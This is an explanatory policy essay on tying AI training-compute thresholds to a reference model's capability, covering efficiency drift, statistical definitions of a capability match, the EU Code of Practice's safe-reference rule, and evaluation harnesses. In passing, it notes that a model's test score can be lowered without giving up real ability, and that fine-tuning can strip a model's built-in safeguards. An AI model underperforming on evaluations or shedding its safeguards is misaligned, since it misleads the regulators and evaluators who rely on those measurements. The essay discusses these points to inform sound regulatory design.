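# Capability Equivalence to a Reference Model in AI Compute Thresholds

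## Compute thresholds and why some would tie them to a reference model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union and California both have such thresholds. The purpose of a threshold is to identify, among a very large number of AI models, the few that a regulator ought to look at.

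Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, so the same threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability a few years after lawmakers set it. Some proposals would correct for this by tying the threshold to the capability of one particular model, called the reference model. The threshold would come down when developers could match that model with less compute.

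### What regulators count, and why

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of the NVIDIA A100, a chip that many AI developers have used. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at that rate comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, a developer would need about 1,000 of these chips running continuously at full speed, and to reach 10^26 about 10,000. In practice it would need more, since real training runs fall well short of a chip's rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate the cost at roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. Those estimates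 assume a rental price they call optimistic, and they leave out staff and everything except the main training run.

Regulators care about harm, but nobody can directly measure the harm a model will do. Training compute is a stand-in with some practical advantages. Developers know the figure before training starts, because using thousands of chips for months takes planning. The recitals of the EU's AI Act make this point, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes: training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". The figure is also easy to calculate, either from the size of the model and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Outsiders can check it too, since a cloud company can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

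It is also hard for developers to get under a compute threshold without weakening their models. With a given training method, using less compute produces a worse model, whereas a developer can often lower a model's test score without giving up much real ability. A high threshold also exempts university groups and most start-ups, since they can't afford enough compute to cross it.

Compute is only loosely linked to risk, though. More compute lowers a model's error in predicting text, lower error tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk, but there are exceptions at every stage. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use it only as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would be examined more closely, and the results would determine which safety measures their developers must take.

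The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), these rules began to apply in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later. The research service has since updated this timeline.

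The American figure, 10^26, first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's legislature put the same number into SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and then into SB 53, the state's frontier AI law of 2025.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and names "algorithmic improvements" as one reason to do so. Pressure to amend it has come mostly from those who want it raised. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary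 legislation* (2026), which relied on press reports of an internal note. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to any update and that tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

The July 2026 amendment of the AI Act postponed many duties but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's copy of the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, still gives a threshold of 10^25, and no later change had been found by the autumn.

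### How a fixed number drifts

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a training method needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find better model designs, training procedures or data. If methods become three times as efficient over a year, a developer who spends 10^26 FLOP at the end of that year gets a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. A developer who only wants to match what 10^26 FLOP produced at the start of the year now needs about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a 10^26 threshold no longer covers that model.

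Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford 10^26 operations, but it doesn't change the capability those operations produce. Article 51(3) lists "increased hardware efficiency" next to algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that its inclusion reflects a misunderstanding. A threshold tied to a reference model would change only with algorithmic efficiency.

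Researchers often express gains from better training methods as effective compute, which is the compute an older method would have needed to reach a model's performance on a chosen measure. Say a new model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and last year's method would have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the same score on some test. The new model's effective compute is then 9 × 10^25 FLOP, three times its training compute. This figure depends on the measure chosen. On a different test, last year's method might have needed only 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the new model's score, and the model's effective compute would then be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

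A threshold tied to a reference model uses the same comparison in reverse. Effective compute starts from a new model and asks how much compute the old method would have needed to equal it; the threshold starts from an old model and asks how little compute the new methods need. If the efficiency gain is threefold at every scale, a limit of 10^26 on effective compute and a limit of 3.3 × 10^25 on actual compute catch the same models. (Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.)

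### The design in four steps

1. The regulator names a reference model, R.
2. It defines a match, the relation that a new model must bear to R to count as equally capable or more capable under a stated test.
3. It finds the least training compute with which a developer can now build a model that matches R.
4. It makes that amount the new threshold, and repeats the last two steps at intervals.

Let the threshold T(t) be the least compute needed to train a model that matches R using the methods available at time t. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a constant factor g each year, then T(t) = T(0) / g^t, where t is in years.

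If R needed 10^26 FLOP with the best methods of its day, and training efficiency triples each year, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Soon after that, it drops below the current European threshold. (Published estimates of the real rate vary widely.) Developers can still compare their plans with a single number before training begins, which is the main practical advantage of a compute threshold, and only the regulator has to run tests.

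### Whether to track a fixed capability at all

The argument for tying a compute threshold to a reference model is that if a model deserved oversight because of its capabilities, a later model with the same capabilities deserves it too, no matter how little compute was used to train it. Heim and Koessler accept that lowering the threshold at the rate that algorithmic efficiency improves would keep it tied to a given level of capability.

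The leading developers will probably stay above a fixed compute threshold even as their methods become more efficient. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that the industry has tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models instead of spending less on compute. The models that fall below the threshold are more likely to come from followers, who match last year's capability with a fraction of the compute. How much risk a fixed threshold misses therefore depends on how dangerous last year's capability still is.

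Heim and Koessler's first reason for doubt is that a model with the same capabilities may become less dangerous over time. Society can adapt as defenders get the same tools as attackers and institutions learn to cope, so a model that looked alarming on release may pose much less risk three years later. The risk can also grow, for instance if malicious users become more numerous or more able. In their view, algorithmic efficiency sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. Regulators also impose duties on the largest models because those models might be dangerous and nobody yet knows. If experience shows that models of a certain level are fairly harmless, the threshold ought to rise.

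This seems a better argument for replacing R from time to time than for having no reference model. A regulator convinced that society has adapted to R can name a stronger model. But doing so takes away some of the design's appeal, which is that measurements move the threshold. Nobody has a measure of how far society has adapted, so somebody would have to judge when to replace R.

The other objection is that the threshold would come to cover many more developers. Three years of threefold annual gains would lower it from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that would reduce the cost of reaching it from $70 million to about $2.6 million. They also cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, which would reduce the cost further, to about $1 million. At that price, start-ups and some academic groups could reach the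 threshold, and the regulator would have many more models to supervise. Erben and colleagues also emphasize the regulator's capacity. They advise against trying to track a fixed level of capability, would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the European figure to 10^26 FLOP.

The strength of this objection depends on the duties imposed. A notification form is a small burden for a firm that has just spent $1 million on compute, but a full programme of evaluations and security measures could put it out of business. A dangerous capability is also no safer when a small firm has it. Heim and Koessler similarly concede that a regulator who raises the threshold as hardware gets cheaper, to spare small developers, accepts more risk for society.

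Both objections depend on what the threshold is for, which Erben and colleagues put to the Commission as an open question. It could help regulators see what is coming, or it could cover every model at a particular level of capability. For the first purpose, the threshold should rise with the leading models. The AI Act arguably leans towards this purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read this as a moving standard. Only the second purpose calls for a fixed reference model and a compute threshold that falls over time.

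### Why the definition of a match decides the number

Suppose a legislature chooses the second purpose and names as R a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. A year later, the regulator looks for the model that matches R with the least training compute. The figures here are invented, but the pattern is realistic. If a match means predicting unseen text as well as R does, that model might have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If it means equalling R's average over a set of standard exams, 3.3 × 10^25 might be enough. If it means equalling R at mathematics alone, 10^25 could be enough, because a developer can focus a small model on one subject.

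For the same R and year, the new threshold varies sixfold depending on the test. A company planning a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would be exempt from the duties under the text-prediction test but subject to them under the exam average. The gap also grows with each update. If the same rates held for a second year, the three tests would give thresholds of 3.6 × 10^25, 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, the highest 36 times the lowest.

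The least compute needed to match R is also hard to determine. The regulator sees only the models that developers have built, and each one that matches R shows only that the minimum is no higher than the compute that model used. To get a closer estimate, someone would have to train models with and without particular improvements and compare the results. Erben and colleagues call such experiments prohibitively expensive and ask whether the enforcement authorities could set aside money for a few well-chosen ones.

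More money would narrow that estimate, but it would not settle what counts as a match. Heim and Koessler report the same gap in work on effective compute, where researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use or whether to take it before or after the later rounds of training that improve a model's skills. If a new model writes better code than R but does worse at chemistry, further testing cannot show whether it is R's equal until someone decides how much each skill should count.

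## Direction, margin and burden of proof in a match

Suppose a regulator uses only one test with one score, so it doesn't have to weigh coding against chemistry. Calling a new model "equivalent" to the reference model R can still mean four things. Let d be the new model's true score minus R's, in percentage points. A model's true score is what it would get on an endless supply of similar questions, which a real test only estimates. Let m be the margin, the largest shortfall against R that still counts as a match.

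1. The two scores are close in both directions: −m < d < m.
2. The new model is at least as good as R, give or take the margin: d > −m. It may be better by any amount.
3. The new model is better on every test the regulator runs: d > 0 each time.
4. Nobody has shown that the two models differ.

A threshold needs the second meaning. Suppose no company has built a model that only matches R, but one has built a clearly better model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching R's level then takes no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold should fall to that figure or lower. Under the first meaning, the better model wouldn't count because it lies outside the band. There is also no reason for a law aimed at models as capable as R to exempt more capable ones. The AI Act's phrase for high-impact capabilities, "match or exceed", is one-sided too.

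Requiring the new model to beat R on every test is too strict. If the two models are equally good, chance decides each test, and the new model has only about a one in a thousand chance of winning all ten of ten tests with independent results. The rule would also let a developer avoid a match by leaving its model weak in one subject.

The fourth meaning describes the evidence rather than the models. A ten-question test will rarely reveal a difference between two models of roughly similar ability, so almost any such pair would pass. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one made smaller to reduce running costs, performs as well as the original. None of the sources had stated a margin in advance. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, but readers have no standard to check them against.

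### How drug regulators test for "no worse"

Drug regulators already use non-inferiority trials to judge whether a new drug is not much worse than the standard one. Doctors may need to know only that much, because the new drug may be cheaper or easier to take. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains how these trials work. In an ordinary trial, researchers start from the assumption that the two drugs work equally well and look for data that contradict it. In a non-inferiority trial, they start from the assumption that the new drug is worse by more than a set margin. If the trial is too small to contradict that assumption, the drug fails. An equivalence trial tests whether the new drug is either worse or better by more than the margin, and companies use it to show that a generic drug behaves like the original.

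Researchers fix the margin, m, and then compute a confidence interval for the difference between the drugs. A 90% interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in 90% of repeated trials. If the whole interval lies above −m, the new drug is non-inferior. If it lies between −m and +m, the two drugs are equivalent.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, a 2026 paper on an AI detection model, borrows this procedure and describes a drug trial, CAP-IT, that used it. The trial compared lower doses and shorter courses of a treatment with higher doses and longer courses. The investigators set a margin of 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, and they concluded that the lighter treatment was non-inferior.

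### A worked example

For a compute threshold, R takes the place of the standard drug. Suppose R answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, or 80%, and a new model answers 385, or 77%. The margin is 5 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 500) ≈ 2.6 percentage points.

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed difference of −3, so it runs from about −7.3 to +1.3. It includes values both below and above −5, so the regulator can't conclude that the new model matches R or that it falls short.

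The burden of proof then determines whether the new model counts as a match. It does if the regulator presumes a match until somebody proves a shortfall of more than 5 points, but not if somebody has to prove the match.

With 5,000 questions and the same percentages, the interval shrinks to between −4.35 and −1.65. It lies entirely above −5, so the new model matches R no matter who bears the burden of proof. Because the interval is also entirely below zero, the new model is measurably worse than R, but by an amount the margin treats as too small to matter. Schumi and Wittes point out that a drug can likewise be both "inferior" and "non-inferior" in the same trial.

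| What "equivalent" means | 500 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points in either direction | Not shown | Yes |
| At least as good, within 5 points | Not shown | Yes |
| Better than R | Not shown | No |
| Not shown to be different | Yes | No |

In the last row, better evidence turns a match into a failure even though neither score has changed. The opposite mistake is to treat every detectable difference as important. Four models had measurably different scores on the English and Korean versions of the puzzle benchmark *NOLLI* (2026), but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the margin of 10.

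The burden of proof greatly affects the outcome when tests are small. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a company deciding whether to replace a model with an update that was actually slightly worse than the company's tolerance allowed. Each trial used 512 examples. The company wrongly accepted the update in 2.9% of trials when it required proof that the update was within tolerance, in 41% when it went by the raw scores alone, and in 93% when it accepted the update unless a test had detected harm.

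If a match must be proven, some models that do match R will fail the test. With 500 questions and a 5-point margin, a new model exactly as good as R has only about a 63% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 800 questions. For a model that is actually 3 points worse, which still counts as a match, an 80% chance would take about 5,200.

Regulators can reduce these numbers by giving both models the same questions and comparing them answer by answer, since models tend to fail on the same hard ones. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, the interval in the 500-question example narrows to −6.3 to +0.3. Singh calculates that on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, about 2,200 questions are enough to show that a compressed model is within 2 points of its original. Without pairing, it would take about 7,700. A separately trained model probably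 agrees with R less often than a compressed copy does, so pairing would reduce the number of questions by less.

### How wide the margin should be

A small change in the margin can reverse the result. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a comparison with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 failed at a margin of 5 points but would have passed at 7, so the paper reports "near-parity" rather than a match. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of models by their error in predicting text, and finds five pairs equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all ten at 0.03.

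For this reason the regulator should fix the margin before anyone sees the results. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comment until May 2026, strongly discourages changing it afterwards. The agency also rejects choosing a margin just because a trial of affordable size can meet it. (It asks for 95% intervals, which are wider than the 90% ones used here, but the verdicts in the worked example would stay the same.) A wider margin is tempting because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. For compressed models on MMLU, Singh gives 962 questions for a 3-point margin, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point.

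In medicine, the margin has a natural upper limit, which is the standard drug's estimated benefit over a placebo. A margin that wide could let a useless drug pass, so statisticians choose a smaller one that preserves, say, half the benefit, as Schumi and Wittes describe. A regulator could do the same with an older model in the placebo's role, choosing one that it is content to leave unregulated. If that model scores 70% to R's 80%, a margin of more than 10 points would let it count as a match for R, and a 5-point margin would preserve half of R's lead.

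That still doesn't tell the regulator whether 5 points is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency insists that preserving a fraction of the benefit does not by itself justify a margin, and that the drug company must explain what the loss would mean for patients. The equivalent for AI would be an explanation of what 5 points on the test mean for the risk of serious harm, which does not exist for most tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI developers, warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly to real-world capacity for harm.

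The margin also lowers the threshold directly. If ten times as much compute raised a model's score by 20 points, a model 5 points below R would need about 1.8 times less compute than one that equals R. The 20-point figure is invented, and the relation is rarely so regular. On that assumption, if equalling R takes 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the model within the margin that uses the least compute takes about 1.9 × 10^25, and the threshold will tend towards that lower figure. A regulator who wants the threshold to represent R's own level has to narrow the margin or correct the result upwards.

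Poor tests also create false matches. Suppose a faulty program marks one answer in five by coin toss. A true gap of 6 points then looks like 4.8, and the weaker model falls within a 5-point margin. Adding questions would only make the regulator more confident in the wrong conclusion. Drug trials have the same weakness. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients end up taking the other group's drug, the chance of a false finding of non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8 and 10%. Prompting one model better than the other can also distort the gap in either direction.

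### The cheapest match may be a false one

In looking for the cheapest match, the regulator may test many models, and it only takes one pass to bring the threshold down. Suppose 20 of them fall just short of R, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If the model with the least training compute that appears to match the reference does so only by luck, the threshold falls too far, and companies that should have been exempt have to comply. Mistakes in the other direction usually do less damage, because when a true match fails by bad luck, the regulator can use the match with the next-lowest compute.

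The 64% is close to a worst case for a rule that requires proof of a match, because a model far below the margin has much less than a 5% chance of passing. The results also aren't independent if every model faces the same questions and is compared with the same recorded score for R. If that score happened to understate R's capability, several false matches may turn up at once, and in other years there may be none. False matches become much more likely if the regulator presumes a match until somebody proves otherwise, because a model just outside the margin then has about a 95% chance of counting as a match.

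Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates that were all slightly too weak. Without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error among the candidates cut this to 3.0%. With 20 models, the same correction would allow each one a 0.25% chance of a false match instead of 5%, which requires a larger test.

There are two other remedies. The regulator could test the models in an order fixed in advance, starting with the one that used the most compute, and stop at the first failure. That keeps the overall error at 5%, but the regulator could miss an efficient model if one that used more compute failed first. Or the regulator could use one set of questions to find the apparent match that used the least compute, then confirm it with a new set. This seems the most practical of the three because it adds only one test, though the regulator would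 need a supply of unused questions.

### When each match becomes the next reference

Developers withdraw old models, and a regulator may then find it convenient to replace R with a model that recently matched it. Suppose R scores 80% and the margin is 3 points. A model that scores 77% matches R and becomes the new reference, a model that scores 74% matches that one, and after five steps a model that scores 65% counts as R's equal. Each comparison is sound, but together they lower the standard by 15 points. At the invented rate of 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that would lower the threshold by a factor of more than five.

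Medical researchers call this biocreep. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next generation of trials. Schumi and Wittes warn that if the margins are too wide, the last drug in the series could be worse than a placebo.

Comparing every new model with the original R prevents the drift. Zhang and colleagues list this among their remedies, along with a limit on the total decline over all steps. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on trials of migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins partly on the original drug's own placebo trials. For AI, somebody would have to keep a working copy of R, because its old scores help little once the tests change.

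Two models can each match a fixed reference without matching each other. *Generic orphan drug substitution* gives the example of two generics, one near the bottom of the permitted range and one near the top, which are each equivalent to the brand-name drug but not to each other. This matters less for a threshold, since the regulator only compares each model with R.

### A working rule in the EU's Code of Practice

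European regulation already contains a rule for comparing a new model with a reference model. Developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. Under Appendix 2 of that chapter, a developer that has signed the Code can claim that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". If the claim holds, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for the risk in question.

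The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. To serve as a safe reference model, a model must meet three requirements:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
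3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant, up-to-date, quick benchmarks, all its scores are lower than the reference model's or equal to them "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
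3. No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other grounds to expect one.

The Code also requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and gaps in the developer's knowledge of the reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

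This arrangement seems to guard against drift, because a new model that skipped part of the assessment presumably can't become the next reference. The weak point is the start of the chain, where models released before July 2025 can qualify without that assessment.

The Code gives no number for a "negligible margin of error", so the phrase can be read loosely. Suppose a new model scores 83% on 500 questions and the reference scores 80%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +7 points, so a developer could say that the test shows no difference, although the new model might be 7 points better. The developer would be using the fourth meaning of "equivalent", and a smaller test would make the claim easier to support because the interval would be wider.

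The safety margin supports a stricter reading, in which the upper end of the interval must stay below a small allowance. With an allowance of 1 point and 500 questions, the new model would have to score a little more than 3 points below the reference. The 77% model in the worked example would narrowly fail, because its interval reached +1.3. A model exactly as good as the reference would need nearly 20,000 questions for an 80% chance of passing, or perhaps 12,000 if the developer paired the answers. Few quick benchmarks are that long, so this reading would mostly benefit models that are clearly weaker than the reference.

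The Code's rule tests for the opposite of what a threshold needs. Under Appendix 2, a developer has to show that its model is no more capable than the reference, and the danger is a score that is too high. A threshold needs a test of whether a model is at least as capable as R, where the danger is missing one that is. The same model can satisfy both tests. With 5,000 questions, the 77% model is within 5 points of R and also no more capable than R, so the first result could bring it under the law and the second could qualify it for lighter duties.

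If doubt is to lead to more oversight, the burden of proof must also reverse. Under the Code, the developer must prove that its model is no more capable or else complete the full assessment. Under a capability threshold, a model would count as a match unless someone proved it less capable than R. METR's template works this way for chemical and biological weapons. It names three models whose developers took precautions because they couldn't rule out the danger. Any model with similar scores on biological tests is also presumed dangerous unless later evidence shows otherwise.

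This presumption is reasonable for deciding whether one particular model needs safeguards, since its developer can answer with more evidence. It works badly for setting a threshold that applies to every company. The threshold is set by the matching model that used the least training compute, so one model that nobody had tested properly could lower it for everyone. The regulator should therefore demand proof of a match when setting the threshold and confirm it on new questions, even though the threshold will then sometimes come down later than it should.

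## The conditions under which two models are compared

A model's test score depends partly on how the testers set it up. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day, in two different pieces of testing software. If models matched when their scores were within 5 points, Astra in one set-up would not match Astra in the other. A definition that names only the models, and not how they are set up and run, therefore doesn't determine whether they match.

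Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and running time used to bring out what a model can do. A regulator comparing a new model with the reference model R has to choose the elicitation for both.

### Which version of each model

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it, for instance by fine-tuning it on good answers. Post-training uses little compute but can change scores enormously. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was trained by people to follow instructions, using about 0.3% of the original training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this improved instruction-following more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, though it made no difference on many other language tests. A base model might fail to match a post-trained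 R just because it doesn't answer the question it is given.

The simplest rule is to test the finished, post-trained version and count all the compute that went into it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point to recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which already counts compute this way by including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in a model's total.

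Post-training also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, and developers often add filters. With refusals on, a model that can explain how to make a toxin but refuses can score as low as one that can't. A threshold applies before training starts, when nobody can tell what safeguards the finished model will have or how well they will work. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, although controls on the platform that serves it may survive. Both models should therefore be tested with refusals off. The regulator would need the developers' help with this. OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026).

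### Tools and surrounding software

A harness is the software that passes a test's questions to a model and carries out the model's actions. It can also give the model tools, such as a web browser, or manage its memory. In one case that Davidson and colleagues review, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train.

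Astra's two scores come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations instead of dropping the early parts.

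The 62.7% and the 99.9% also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the same setting, the gap is still very large:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

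Astra scored higher and cost less to run in OpenAI's harness with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same two features raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are evidence that the effect is real.

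The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that had been scored in the Standard harness. A regulator could make the same mistake by comparing a new model's published score with a score recorded years earlier for R.

Using the same harness for every model can favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it handicaps them more than models that never relied on it. People who misuse a model will also choose whatever software works best. If a threshold is meant to track what people can do with a model, it is better to let each model use the harness that suits it, from a list of permitted tools. ARC Prize regards its Standard harness, which is the same for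 every model, as the fair way to compare companies, but it now reports results from both approaches separately.

### Post-training gains as equivalent compute

Davidson and colleagues tried to put all these improvements on one scale, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with an enhancement, such as a tool or a better prompt. They then estimate C′, the training compute that the same kind of model would need to reach that score without the enhancement. The gain is C′/C.

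Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning a model to use an enhancement typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, but some enhancements multiplied the compute needed for each answer by 100 or more. The survey included no new experiments and reports little confidence in any single estimate. The gain depends on the test. Training a model further on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth about 5 times the compute on science tests and more than 67 times on mathematics.

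Gains of this size can lower a threshold substantially. Suppose R took 10^26 FLOP to train and the regulator tests it without an enhancement that all the new models have. If the enhancement raises scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, a new model can equal R's score with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, even if training methods have not improved. The threshold then falls to a fifth of its old level.

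Whether the compute threshold should fall as tools improve depends on which tools the regulator gives the reference model, R. If both models get today's tools, the comparison isolates progress in training, but R's score rises as tools improve, so the threshold no longer tracks a fixed capability. If R keeps the tools it had when lawmakers chose it, the standard stays fixed, and the threshold falls whenever anyone finds a way to meet that standard with less compute. Keeping R's original tools fits the purpose of the design better, but it requires eliciting R's abilities thoroughly at the start, because a poorly prompted R would set the standard too low for as long as it remained the reference.

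Davidson and colleagues wrote before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that such models weaken the link between training compute and capability that compute thresholds rely on. In Astra's results, going from low to maximum reasoning, with no change in training compute, raised the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by less than one point in the Provider Adapter harness, where the score was already close to 100%. Converting the 45 points into a compute-equivalent gain would take a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute.

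### Three rules for inference compute

Inference compute is the compute a model uses to answer questions, as opposed to the compute used to train it. Suppose a small model trained with 10^25 FLOP reaches R's score only if it uses 100 times as much inference compute per question as R, for example by trying each problem many times and choosing the best attempt. The regulator could test both models with equal inference compute, with equal spending on inference, or with as much inference compute as each needs to do its best. The scores below are invented, and the margin is zero for simplicity.

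| Rule | R | Small model | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute per question | 80% | 65% | No |
| Equal money, at the same prices | 80% | 65% | No |
| Equal money, after compute becomes 100 times cheaper | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Small model at its best, R as first tested | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Both at their best | 90% | 80% | No |

Equal compute is the easiest rule to apply, but it misses what a determined user could do. If R costs 5 cents a question, the small model costs $5 for an answer of the same quality. Someone planning a single attack would readily pay that, but someone who wanted a million fraudulent messages would not, because the bill would rise from $50,000 to $5 million. Davidson and colleagues similarly say that inference costs hardly matter for showing that a model can do something once, but matter for using it on a large scale.

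Equal money sounds closer to what users care about, but it would make the threshold respond to hardware prices, when its purpose is to respond only to better methods. If R's budget stays fixed in dollars, the small model will eventually become a match because chips get cheaper. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, with compute per dollar doubling every 2.1 years, that would take about 14 years. Developers also set the prices of their own models, so one that wanted to avoid a match could charge more.

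Comparing the best performance each model can reach comes nearest to measuring capability, but someone has to limit the resources each model may use. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. Beyond that, most abilities stop improving. Mathematics and coding continue to improve, and 100,000 to a million times the inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. These figures come from a 2023 analysis, so the trade-off may differ for reasoning models. If the estimates hold, a match test with no limit on inference could lower a 10^26 threshold to 10^24, or to 10^22 for a test of mathematics alone.

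Their own remedy adds the extra inference to the model's training total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the usual amount per request would count as a 10^26 model. This would close a gap in the present rules, since none of the thresholds that Ansari reviews count inference. It would also make a compute threshold much less practical. A developer knows its training compute in advance, but its customers decide later how long to run the model, so the same model would have a different total for each customer.

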